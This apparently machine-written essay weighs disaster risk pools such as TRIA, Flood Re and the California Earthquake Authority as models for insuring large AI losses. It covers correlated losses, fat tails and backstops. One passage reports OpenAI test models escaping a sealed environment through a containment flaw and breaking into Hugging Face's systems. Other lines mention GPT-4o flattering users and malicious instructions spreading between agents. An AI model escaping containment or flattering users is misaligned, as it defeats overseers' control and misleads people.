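# Disaster risk pools as models for paying for large AI accidents

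## How disaster pools work and how AI accidents are insured today

In a disaster risk pool, many insurers, firms or states share the losses from a hazard such as flood, earthquake or terrorism, often with government support. Most large pools were created after a disaster, when private insurers withdrew their cover or charged more than most buyers would pay.

Some researchers want a similar arrangement for large AI losses, meaning billions of dollars or more in harm from the failure or misuse of an AI system. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on the nuclear power industry's. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, recommends that Congress prepare a federal guarantee for the largest AI losses. Disaster pools are an imperfect model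 because most of them insure people against a hazard they did not cause, while an AI scheme would often insure the firms that create the hazard.

### Premiums, capital and layers

An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for specified losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and each with a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year (the real chance is far lower). The insurer should expect ten fires and $3 million of claims that year, so each owner's share of the expected loss is $3,000.

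Ten fires a year is only the average. Even if the fires are unrelated, about one year in twelve will have fifteen or more. An insurer that wants to survive 199 years out of 200 needs enough money for 19 fires, which is $5.7 million. Premiums of $3,000 a house supply $3 million of that. The other $2.7 million is capital, money that investors put at risk and that the insurer has to hold every year. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, that adds $270 to each premium, not counting the insurer's offices and staff.

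If the same houses were all in one valley and the risk were a flood that destroyed all of them once a century, instead of separate fires, the expected loss would still be $3,000 a house each year. But an insurer would need capital to cover a $300 million loss in the year of the flood, and the return on that capital would cost nearly $30,000 a house every year. Few owners would pay that much. Most of the pools described below exist because of some version of this problem.

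Insurers seldom carry a large risk alone. Suppose a chemical company buys a policy that covers damage up to $500 million. The company bears the first $10 million of any loss, which is called its retention. The insurer keeps the part of the loss between $10 million and $100 million and buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for the part between $100 million and $500 million. Each part is called a layer. After a loss of $700 million, the company pays $10 million, the insurer $90 million and the reinsurer $400 million. The company also bears the remaining $200 million, which is above the policy's limit. If it cannot pay, whoever suffered the damage bears that loss.

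A risk pool spreads these layers across more payers. Usually, members pay premiums into a common fund, the fund buys reinsurance, and a government may provide a backstop, which is a promise to pay losses above a set amount. Seven schemes come up repeatedly below.

| Scheme | Hazard | Founding event | Whom it insures | Who pays last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), United States, 2002 | Terrorism | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Businesses, through their insurers | Federal government, up to a yearly cap |
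| Pool Re, Britain, 1993 | Terrorism | IRA bombings in the City of London, 1992–93 | Owners of commercial property, through their insurers | UK Treasury |
| Flood Re, United Kingdom, 2016 | Flood | No single flood; an agreement between insurers and government ran out | Households at high flood risk, through their insurers | Insurers and private reinsurers, with no formal state guarantee |
| National Flood Insurance Program, United States, 1968 | Flood | Hurricane Betsy, 1965 | Homeowners, tenants and businesses | Federal taxpayers, through Treasury loans |
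| California Earthquake Authority, 1996 | Earthquake | Northridge earthquake, 1994 | Homeowners and tenants | Nobody; it may pay claims only in part |
| Natural hazards scheme, New Zealand, 1945 | Earthquake, landslip, volcanic eruption and other natural hazards | Wairarapa earthquakes, 1942 | Homeowners who hold private fire insurance | New Zealand government |
| CCRIF, Caribbean and Central America, 2007 | Hurricane, earthquake, heavy rain | Hurricane Ivan, 2004 | Mainly governments | The pool's own reserves and private reinsurers |

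TRIA fits the definition loosely, since it has no fund and spreads the government's costs over policyholders only after an attack. In both terrorism cases, private capital withdrew before the government stepped in. According to CSIS, reinsurers abandoned the British terrorism market after the Baltic Exchange and Bishopsgate bombings, and ministers then had to help set up a pool to keep central London insurable. AI has had no comparable event, so anyone designing a scheme now has to do it without the loss figures and political pressure that follow a disaster.

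### Whose loss the insurance pays

First-party cover is insurance that pays policyholders for their own losses. If a homeowner claims for a flooded kitchen, for example, the insurer has to establish that the flood happened, that the policy covered it and what the repairs cost, but nobody has to be at fault.

Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. CSIS describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A policy that paid Hugging Face for its own clean-up would be first-party cover. A policy that paid whatever OpenAI owed Hugging Face would be liability cover, and it would pay only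 after the two companies or a court had settled whether OpenAI owed anything. The companies had no contract with each other. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. The break-in did little real damage, but a similar dispute after a large AI loss could keep victims waiting for years.

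The pools in the table mainly provide first-party cover. TRIA also backs some liability policies, but it doesn't cover the terrorists' own liability. First-party and liability cover differ in more than speed of payment. A homeowner can limit flood damage by raising the electrical sockets but cannot stop the rain, whereas an AI developer decides what to build, how long to test it and when to release it. The terms of a developer's liability cover can therefore increase or reduce the hazard itself. Liability cover also compensates the victims rather than the buyer, so the buyer has less reason to care whether the limit is high enough.

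Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, modelled how judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for the harm they may cause, choose their precautions in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let *h* be the harm from an accident, *y* the firm's assets, *x* its spending on precautions and *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises. The socially best level of precaution minimises *x + p(x)h*. A firm that must pay for any harm it causes, careless or not, cannot lose more than it owns, so if *y* is smaller than *h*, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* and spend too little.

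Suppose a firm with $2 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. A safety programme costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $250 million of expected harm a year. But the firm can lose no more than its $2 billion in assets, so its own expected saving is only $10 million a year, and it turns the programme down. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so the programme would free the firm from liability altogether. That would double its saving to $20 million, which is still a fifth of the programme's cost.

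Shavell also showed that such a firm has a weaker motive to insure. In this example, full cover would cost at least $500 million a year, the expected harm, but would protect the firm against an expected loss of only $20 million. The rest of the premium would protect other people. The firm therefore has little reason to buy full cover unless the law or its customers require it, which is why proposals for AI so often involve compulsion.

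How well this describes real AI companies depends on the size of the accident. The leading developers are rich enough to pay for most ordinary lawsuits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. But developers might not be able to cover a loss of $50 billion, particularly because much of their wealth is in the value of their shares, which the accident would reduce.

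The firms that build products on the developers' models are often much smaller, and their contracts leave them with much of the risk. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which several developers promise to cover for their customers. These contracts bind only the customer, so a third party injured by the system may still sue the developer. But if a court holds only the small firm liable, the firm may be unable to pay.

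### AI cover in late 2026

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND surveyed the American market in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 September 2026, using incident databases, court records and insurers' regulatory filings. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and the largest group has taken no position. One company may do all three in different lines of business.

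State insurance commissioners oversee the wording of most ordinary business policies in the United States, so an insurer that wants to exclude AI from them has to file the new wording first. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the companies seeking them. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026*, from Big I, the trade association of independent insurance agents, attributes over 60 percent of the filings to seven insurers.

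Some exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley's bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could leave the policyholder without cover. According to Hinton, the exclusion also applies to what a company tells the public about AI. If investors sued an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI can do, or for failing to disclose that the company uses AI, the policy would not pay.

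Most insurers take their policy forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026, ISO's optional exclusions for generative AI took effect. They let an insurer remove coverage from general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) caused by generative AI. In July, Verisk confirmed that ISO was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

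These figures do not measure how many businesses have lost cover, because approval only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Romanosky and Robinson had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO wordings. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers are submitting more and more filings to use them.

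In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a grid that set 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 were excluded, 9 had limited cover and 13 had cover available. The 13 included injury and damage to tangible property from defective AI, under general and product liability policies. Those are the harms one would most expect from a severe accident. An insurer that adopts the ISO exclusions removes them from its general liability policies where generative AI is the cause.

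Until that happens, many losses fall under silent cover, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The law firm Fenwick gives two examples: a cyber policy that covers a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology company's liability policy that covers a software error. CSIS treats cover under such policies as generally agreed. RAND's researchers were rightly more cautious, because a policyholder may reasonably expect payment, but the outcome depends on language written before the question arose. Hinton's summary is that silence keeps cover possible but makes a dispute more likely. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated in July 2026 that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in silent cover that nobody has priced. AIUC sells explicit AI policies, so it benefits from a high estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right,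 insurers already hold a large AI risk for which they have collected no premium and set aside no capital.

Some insurers sell explicit cover for AI failures, but only in small amounts. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI system performs below a threshold agreed in advance. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer for errors such as invented facts, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives a range of $2 million to $50 million for specialist policies, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. Such a policy would easily cover the loss from a chatbot that misquotes a fare, but a $50 million limit would pay only one percent of a $5 billion loss.

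Limits are low despite strong demand. In the Geneva Association's survey of businesses in six countries, more than 90 percent said they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. Firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident were the most eager to buy. This should worry insurers, because these customers may also be the most likely to claim.

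The Geneva Association also tested generative AI against the nine criteria that insurers have used since the 1980s to judge whether they can cover a risk, and found that it fails three outright. One is the maximum possible loss, which could be too large because so many businesses depend on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Another is information, because an insurer can rarely see which models a customer uses or how carefully it uses them.

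Past cases offer insurers little help in pricing a severe accident, such as an AI system disabling a power grid, because most involved other kinds of harm. In one database that the RAND researchers examined, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits concerned intellectual property or training data. In another, 599 of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes.

AI developers have somewhat more cover than their customers, but not much for their size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry does not yet have enough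 capacity (the capital that insurers and reinsurers will commit to one kind of risk) for the companies that build frontier models.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer that a firm owns and uses to cover itself. A captive can buy reinsurance and may be cheaper than an outside insurer. But apart from any reinsurance, its money is still the firm's own, so it does little for victims whose losses exceed what the firm can pay.

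*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on GovAI's website, argues more optimistically that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Those limits would be at least twenty times the largest specialist limit today but would still be smaller than the worst losses.

Anthropic warned investors of the same problem in the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, before selling shares for the first time. Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, the company said, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the harm from a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance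 industry in the aggregate". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company doubted insurers' expertise as well as their capital.

Companies fill prospectuses with warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurers' capacity, because it agrees with what Aon's broker has said and with the limits that insurers sell.

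## Why pooling does not remove correlated losses

The flood in the valley destroyed every house or none, while the house fires were independent of one another. Most hazards fall between these extremes, and the correlation between two policies' losses measures where they fall. It is 0 when a loss on one policy does not change the chance of a loss on the other, and 1 when the two losses always occur together.

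### The floor under a pool's risk

Take *n* policies of the same kind. Let σ² be the variance of the loss on each (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread), and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the total loss is the sum of *n* separate variances and *n(n − 1)* covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

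σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding members to a pool shrinks the second term, (1 − ρ)/*n*, towards zero. The first term, ρ, does not depend on *n*, so the variance of the pool's average loss cannot fall below ρσ², however many members join.

Suppose 10,000 policyholders each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $100 million, whatever the correlation. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million, and a year costing $150 million will practically never happen. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is about $315 million. In most years the pool will pay less than $100 million, and occasionally it will pay many times as much. Adding members would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.1, a pool of 10,000 policies and a pool of a million are both about as risky for their size as a pool of ten independent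 policies.

In this example, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one policyholder has a loss, the chance that any given other policyholder has one in the same year rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent. At a correlation of 0.01, the chance rises only to 2 percent, an increase an insurer could easily miss in its records.

*The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) calculates what an insurer would have to charge for the same portfolio to survive 199 years out of 200. The table gives the paper's results as multiples of the expected loss. The last row extends the paper's method to a correlation of 0.1.

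| Correlation between two policies | Chance of a loss if another policyholder has one | Standard deviation of the total | Price as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $10 million | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | $33 million | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 2% | $100 million | 3.58 |
| 0.1 | 11% | $315 million | About 9 |

The method treats the total loss as a bell curve, which fits badly at high correlations, so the last figure is rough.

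Kousky and Cooke showed that going without disaster insurance can be sensible for people in danger, though economists often blame it on irrational buyers. In their model, a moderately cautious homeowner would pay a premium of 1.26 times the expected loss if the house made up between 37.5 and 98.8 percent of the owner's wealth. Richer owners would rather bear the risk, and poorer ones could not afford the premium. Nobody in the model would buy insurance at 3.58 times the expected loss.

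These prices are too high because the calculation assumes that one year's premiums must cover the full cost of a disaster. A real insurer can raise most of that money from investors and charge policyholders only for the return on it. At the 10 percent return assumed in the previous section, the price at a correlation of 0.01 would be about 1.3 times the expected loss, not 3.58 times. Correlation would still raise prices and reduce demand, but demand would collapse completely only if the insurer had no outside capital.

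Kousky and Cooke also measured correlations in real claims, using federal flood insurance payments by US county from 1980 to 2006, adjusted for county income. Across 500 random pairs of counties, the average correlation was 0.04, and 91 percent of the pairs showed no statistically significant correlation. When they added up the claims within groups of 100 random counties, the average correlation between two groups' totals was 0.23. For groups of 500 counties, it was 0.71. The correlation rises with group size because adding counties together averages out local losses but leaves the variation they share. This is a problem for reinsurance, which spreads one pool's losses in bad years across other pools, because the bad years of large pools tend to coincide.

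### Fat tails and tail dependence

A hazard has a fat tail if the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Kousky and Cooke use a working definition in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is *kx*^(−α) once *x* is large, where *k* and α are positive constants. If α is 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely, and if α is 2, it is a quarter as likely. Probability falls much faster on a bell curve, where a result six standard deviations above the average is more than a million times rarer than a result three above it.

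When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the formula above no longer applies. The historical average also becomes a poor basis for premiums, because losses from one new disaster can exceed the total recorded over decades.

Adding up losses from different places normally thins the tail, because a terrible year in one place coincides with ordinary years elsewhere. Kousky and Cooke found that this worked for American crop insurance when they combined counties in random groups of ten, but that flood claims still had a fat tail in groups of 50.

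Their figures on deaths from natural disasters suggest one reason why tails become fat. Between 1995 and 2007, deaths per county had a very fat tail, but deaths per resident did not. The worst death tolls came from disasters that struck populous counties, not from unusually violent weather. The number of people exposed can matter more than the strength of the hazard, which is a concern for AI because a single model can have hundreds of thousands of business customers.

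Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme losses to occur together. Resources' *Are Catastrophes Insurable* gives the example of a strong earthquake that also starts fires. Formally, it is the probability that one loss exceeds a given percentile of its distribution, given that another loss exceeds the same percentile of its own, as that percentile approaches 100.

Ordinary correlation can entirely miss the tendency of extreme losses to occur together. In Florida, wind and flood damage often have little to do with each other, because rivers can flood without strong winds and some gales bring little rain. A severe hurricane brings both, and Kousky and Cooke found that the highest wind claims and the highest flood claims fell in the same counties and months. Hurricane Katrina led to claims on insurance for cargo, floating casinos and cars, as well as on workers' compensation, health and life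 insurance. Earlier catastrophes had caused few claims on some of these types of insurance. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also led to claims on many types of insurance at once.

An insurer that estimates correlation from ordinary years will tend to hold too little capital for an extreme one, and every year of AI insurance claims so far has been ordinary.

### When sharing leaves insurers worse off

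Even losses from independent catastrophes can be hard to share. Suppose several insurers each have $150 million of capital, and each covers a different town against a disaster that would cost $1 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. A sensible regulator would not allow this, but small numbers make the problem easier to see. On its own, each insurer has a 1 percent chance of failing each year.

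If six of these insurers split all their claims equally, a disaster in any of the six towns will cost each insurer $167 million, which is more than its capital, and all six will fail. The chance of this is 5.9 percent a year. If a seventh insurer joins, each share falls to $143 million, and the insurers will fail only if at least two disasters happen in the same year. The chance of that is 0.2 percent.

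Sharing the risk is therefore worse than bearing it alone when six insurers take part, but much better when seven do. An insurer that doubts whether enough others will join has good reason to stay out. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, call this a nondiversification trap. In their model, insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to trade reinsurance even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully.

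Such traps may arise when losses have fat tails, so that even a share of one catastrophe can ruin an insurer. Insurers must also have limited liability, so that shareholders lose only their capital and the victims bear the rest. In the example, the victims of a disaster would receive $150 million from an insurer acting alone and $900 million from six acting together, so they would do far better under the arrangement that insurers should avoid.

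Buyers can also cause an insurance market to fail. According to *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015), customers who know that their claims are correlated may buy less insurance when an already low price falls further, presumably because they doubt that a cheap insurer could pay everyone at once. The market can then reach a stable equilibrium in which it fails.

Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency might help insurers escape the trap. A government could, for instance, require all seven insurers in the example to join the pool. This is one of the better arguments for a compulsory AI pool, since no single insurer wants to be the first to offer large limits. But requiring insurers to join works only if the disasters are separate events. If one event struck all seven towns, claims would total $7 billion, against combined capital of $1.05 billion,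 even if every insurer had joined.

### How much wider pools help

Natural disaster pools can reduce correlation by adding members from further away. *Increasing countries’ financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling* (Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much this would help low- and middle-income countries exposed to tropical cyclones.

The historical record is too short to show what a once-in-200-years loss looks like, so the study used a computer model to generate more than 90,000 artificial storms based on the climate of 1979 to 2019. It combined the storms' wind speeds with the value of buildings and other assets and their vulnerability to wind to produce 10,000 years of losses for each country. It then averaged each country's losses in its worst 0.5 percent of years, added up these averages, and compared the sum with the whole pool's average loss in its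 own worst 0.5 percent of years.

If the pool's figure is half the sum, the diversification score is 0.5. A score of 0 means pooling achieves nothing, because all members have their worst years together. A search algorithm then looked for the smallest group of countries with the highest score.

CCRIF, the Caribbean and Central American pool, scored 0.48, meaning that it needs 52 cents for every dollar its members would need to cover their worst years separately. Adding the best-suited countries from its own region raised the score to 0.67. Adding the best-suited countries from anywhere in the world raised it to 0.77, which reduced the amount needed to 23 cents. The corresponding scores for the Pacific islands' pool were 0.49, 0.66 and 0.81.

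Most of the gain from pooling comes from combining places that storms do not hit together. The losses of Saint Martin and Sint Maarten, which share one island, had a correlation of 0.95 in extreme years, so insuring both adds little diversification. Jamaica's losses also dominate CCRIF. In the pool's worst years, Jamaica's average loss is 94 percent of its average in its own worst years, so the pool tends to have very large losses whenever Jamaica does. Adding a few distant members with large risks of their own would reduce the pool's dependence on Jamaica.

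These are upper estimates of what a real negotiation could achieve, because the algorithm did not account for politics, and the best pools for South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa needed some of the same countries, so they could not both reach their highest scores. The study also covers only cyclones, while CCRIF also insures against earthquakes and heavy rain, which should already spread its risk somewhat. Even so, a pool clearly benefits more from doubling the distance between its members than from doubling the number of members in one place.

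### One flaw, many customers

Distance would do much less to keep AI losses from happening together. A hurricane that hits Jamaica weakens long before it could reach Vietnam, but a faulty model update can reach customers in both countries on the same day. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable for a great many users at once. The company found that the model was flattering users and reinforcing some people's delusions, and reversed the change about a week later.

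*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the AI insurance company AIUC. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. Many agents also share tools. Researchers found one vulnerability that could leak customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. Researchers have also found vulnerabilities in tools that AI developers use.

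Suppose the 10,000 policyholders in the earlier example divide equally among three dominant models that fail independently. If the choice of model accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each policyholder's losses, the average correlation across the pool is 0.1, the figure that produced a standard deviation of $315 million. Nobody has measured the real percentage. It is probably low for everyday errors, such as a badly configured chatbot inventing a discount, and much higher for the rare failures that could cause large losses.

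Losses can be correlated even among customers of different AI providers. Security researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on models from many developers, as well as malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Agents may also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Even without a technical fault, a court ruling can cause losses at many firms at once by making them liable for a common practice. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. International pooling would help with this legal risk, since an American ruling does not bind a German court.

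Correlated losses may fall short of the worst case for several reasons. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most firms that build AI products keep a second provider as a backup. Developers also patch flaws quickly and replace much of their software every few months, so a hidden defect has less time to harm people than asbestos did. No attack or interaction of the kinds described above has yet caused a catastrophic loss.

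However, a backup is most useful when a model stops working. AI agents often fail by producing plausible but wrong results, and a customer who has not noticed the problem will not switch to the backup.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the risk from dependence on a few models meets six conditions for private insurance. They concluded that it does not meet the conditions that losses be independent and that the maximum loss be bounded, and that no customer would pay a premium that covered the worst case. In public materials on 26 insurance products and exclusions, they found none that covers losses building up across many policyholders. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers control this risk for now by excluding large failures at model providers and keeping coverage limits low.

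Leung and colleagues also say they would be proved wrong if a major model failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting insurers. This is a fair test, and no such case has occurred yet.

A pool for businesses that use AI would have many members, but their losses would be correlated. One flaw in a widely used AI system could produce thousands of claims, each within its policy limit. If the pool had 10,000 policyholders and a third of them each claimed $1 million, it would owe about $3.3 billion.

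A liability pool for the leading developers would have the opposite weakness, too few members. With only three, the (1 − ρ)/*n* term stays large even if their losses are independent. The pool would go years without a serious claim and then receive one far larger than everything it had collected. Policy limits would cap what the insurers owe, but the pool would not compensate victims for losses above those limits.

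### Other years and other hazards

If a pool cannot spread AI losses over enough independent policyholders, it might spread them over time. In the valley, the owners could together save $3 million a year towards a $300 million flood that comes once a century on average. After 20 years they would have $60 million, ignoring interest, and the chance of a flood within those 20 years is 18 percent. Saving works only if the disaster comes after the fund has grown large enough, or if someone lends or guarantees the shortfall until then.

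The members must also still be there to pay. Homeowners in a valley are easy to find 20 years later, but AI firms may fail, merge or move abroad, especially after an accident that leaves the remaining firms with a large bill.

Finally, past losses must help predict future ones. Flood risk changes slowly enough for an insurer to adjust its premiums. Trout and colleagues cite research showing that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. A fund that based its charges on this year's incidents could therefore be badly short of money within two or three years. Fast replacement of software helps in one way, because a flaw that causes losses this year may be gone by the next, which might make AI losses fairly independent from year to year. But premiums collected for today's systems would have to pay for accidents caused by much more powerful ones.

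The other option is to combine AI with unrelated hazards. A global reinsurer already balances Florida hurricanes against Japanese earthquakes, and investors in catastrophe bonds can balance disaster risk against the rest of their savings. Because AI failures do not cause earthquakes, AI risk seems at first to fit well into such a portfolio.

Adding AI risk to a broader portfolio works only if the AI risk is small relative to the rest and a large AI loss does not cause losses elsewhere in the portfolio. In *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures*, Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee studied competing insurers for whom holding capital is costly. They found that insurers selling many kinds of cover are suited to large numbers of essentially independent risks, while insurers specialising in one kind are suited to risks that are few, unequal or correlated. AI catastrophe risk resembles the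 second group, and a homeowner would gain little from buying cover from an insurer whose capital could be wiped out by an AI accident.

Silent cover makes the separation even harder. AI losses could fall under cyber, professional liability and general liability policies at the same time, as Katrina's losses fell under cargo and life insurance. An insurer that regards these three liability and cyber lines as diversified may be holding the same AI risk several times over, and it would have to find that exposure before it could price or exclude it.

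A severe enough accident could also damage the investments that insurers rely on to pay claims. In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years, as insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI and investors pull out. This scenario is not a forecast, and it depends on a panic that governments might prevent. Pooling AI risks with other hazards looks much more promising for smaller accidents, because Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay.

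## Who pays when the fund runs out

If the owners in the valley saved only their expected loss each year, they would need a century to collect the cost of one flood, and the flood would have a 63 percent chance of coming first. That chance is about the same for any rare disaster, so a fund that charges only the expected loss will probably face the disaster before it can pay for it. Charging twice as much lowers the chance to about 40 percent.

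Earthquake pools supplement their savings with money from other sources. A pool's claims-paying capacity is the total it could raise to pay claims, including reinsurance, loans and any payments members have promised to make after a disaster. California, New Zealand and Japan each have a different rule for losses above this total.

### California's five layers

California requires companies that sell home insurance to offer earthquake cover as well. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, many insurers tried to avoid selling either. By the summer of 1996, insurers with 95 percent of the market had stopped or severely restricted sales of new home policies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 1554* (2026). The state created the California Earthquake Authority to take over the earthquake risk.

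The authority's capacity was $19.7 billion at the end of 2022. The California Department of Insurance's *Report of Examination of the California Earthquake Authority* (2024) divides it as follows.

| Layer | Amount | Who provides the money |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $6.1 billion | The authority, mainly from past premiums and investment income |
| Revenue bonds | $2.1 billion | Lenders, whom the authority repays from later income |
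| Reinsurance and similar contracts | $8.9 billion | Reinsurers and investors |
| Policyholder surcharge | $1.0 billion | Lenders at first, then policyholders |
| Assessments | $1.7 billion | The insurers that take part in the scheme |

The authority must exhaust its capital and reinsurance before it can impose the surcharge, and it can call on the insurers only after that. It would borrow up to $1 billion and repay the debt with a surcharge of up to 20 percent on every premium. The full surcharge would raise about $190 million a year on the $956 million of premiums the authority wrote in 2022, so repaying the full $1 billion would take more than five years even without interest. Policyholders could cancel to avoid the surcharge, which would leave fewer people to repay the debt.

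The California Insurance Code sets lifetime limits on both these layers, so money raised from them for one earthquake would not be available for the next. Much of the reinsurance has a similar weakness, because most of the authority's multi-year contracts pay up to a single limit over two, three or four years. Losses from a second earthquake within that time could exceed what remained. Reinsurance is also expensive. The 2022 accounts imply that about half of what customers paid went to reinsurers.

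The CEA's total capacity was still $19.7 billion at the end of 2025 (Gallin, 2026, *CEA’s total reinsurance limit rose to $7.912bn at year-end 2025*). The reinsurance layer had shrunk to $7.9 billion by then, but grew to $8.2 billion by April 2026 (Artemis, 2026, *CEA’s risk transfer grew to $8.2bn at Apr 30th*). Of this, $2.9 billion came from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

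The authority aims to have enough money to pay every claim in full in all but the worst year in 350. That leaves a 0.29 percent chance of falling short in any year, or about 8 percent over a 30-year mortgage. The minimum used to be one year in 400. When the authority lowered that minimum in 2022, the rating agency Fitch downgraded the authority's ratings (Insurance Journal, *Fitch Downgrades California Earthquake Authority’s Ratings; Outlook Stable*, 2022). The dollar amount the authority could pay in claims was not due to fall, but the value of the homes it insured was rising.

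These probabilities come from computer models. When the state's examiners reported in 2024, the authority had never faced a major earthquake, so nobody has seen how the later layers work in practice.

### Paying part of every claim

The state does not guarantee the California Earthquake Authority's debts to policyholders. If claims exceed what the authority can pay, it will pay everyone the same fraction of what they are owed, or pay in instalments. The authority's *Our Financial Strength* gives the example of a fund that can cover only 90 percent of claims and so pays each policyholder 90 percent of what they are owed.

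The California Code of Regulations' *Payment Plan Following Losses that Exceed the Authority's Available Assets* requires the authority's staff to produce a computer estimate of the losses within seven days of a serious earthquake, and the board to meet within 72 hours of receiving it. If the money may run out, the board draws up a payment plan and revises it every 30 days until every claim is dealt with. The state's insurance commissioner must also order the authority to stop selling and renewing policies. The private insurers then have six months to start offering earthquake cover some other way, which is roughly the situation that led the state to set up the authority.

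When people buy a policy, the authority warns them in bold type that it may reduce claim payments. Few California homeowners see the warning, because only about 12 percent have earthquake insurance. Insurers must offer it when they sell a home policy and every two years afterwards, so not knowing about it can't be the main reason so few people have it.

Cost and limited benefits are more likely explanations. The authority collects roughly $900 a year per policy, on top of the owner's ordinary home insurance, and its deductibles range from 5 to 25 percent. The owner of a house insured for $500,000 would pay for the first $25,000 to $125,000 of damage, so many owners would pay premiums for decades and still receive nothing after a moderate earthquake. The law also forbids the authority to lower prices for high-risk homes by charging more for safer ones, so the owners in most danger face the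 highest premiums.

The possibility of partial payment may also deter some buyers, as in the model of correlated claims described earlier, but it is probably a minor reason. The authority says it could pay every claim if the 1906 San Francisco earthquake happened again.

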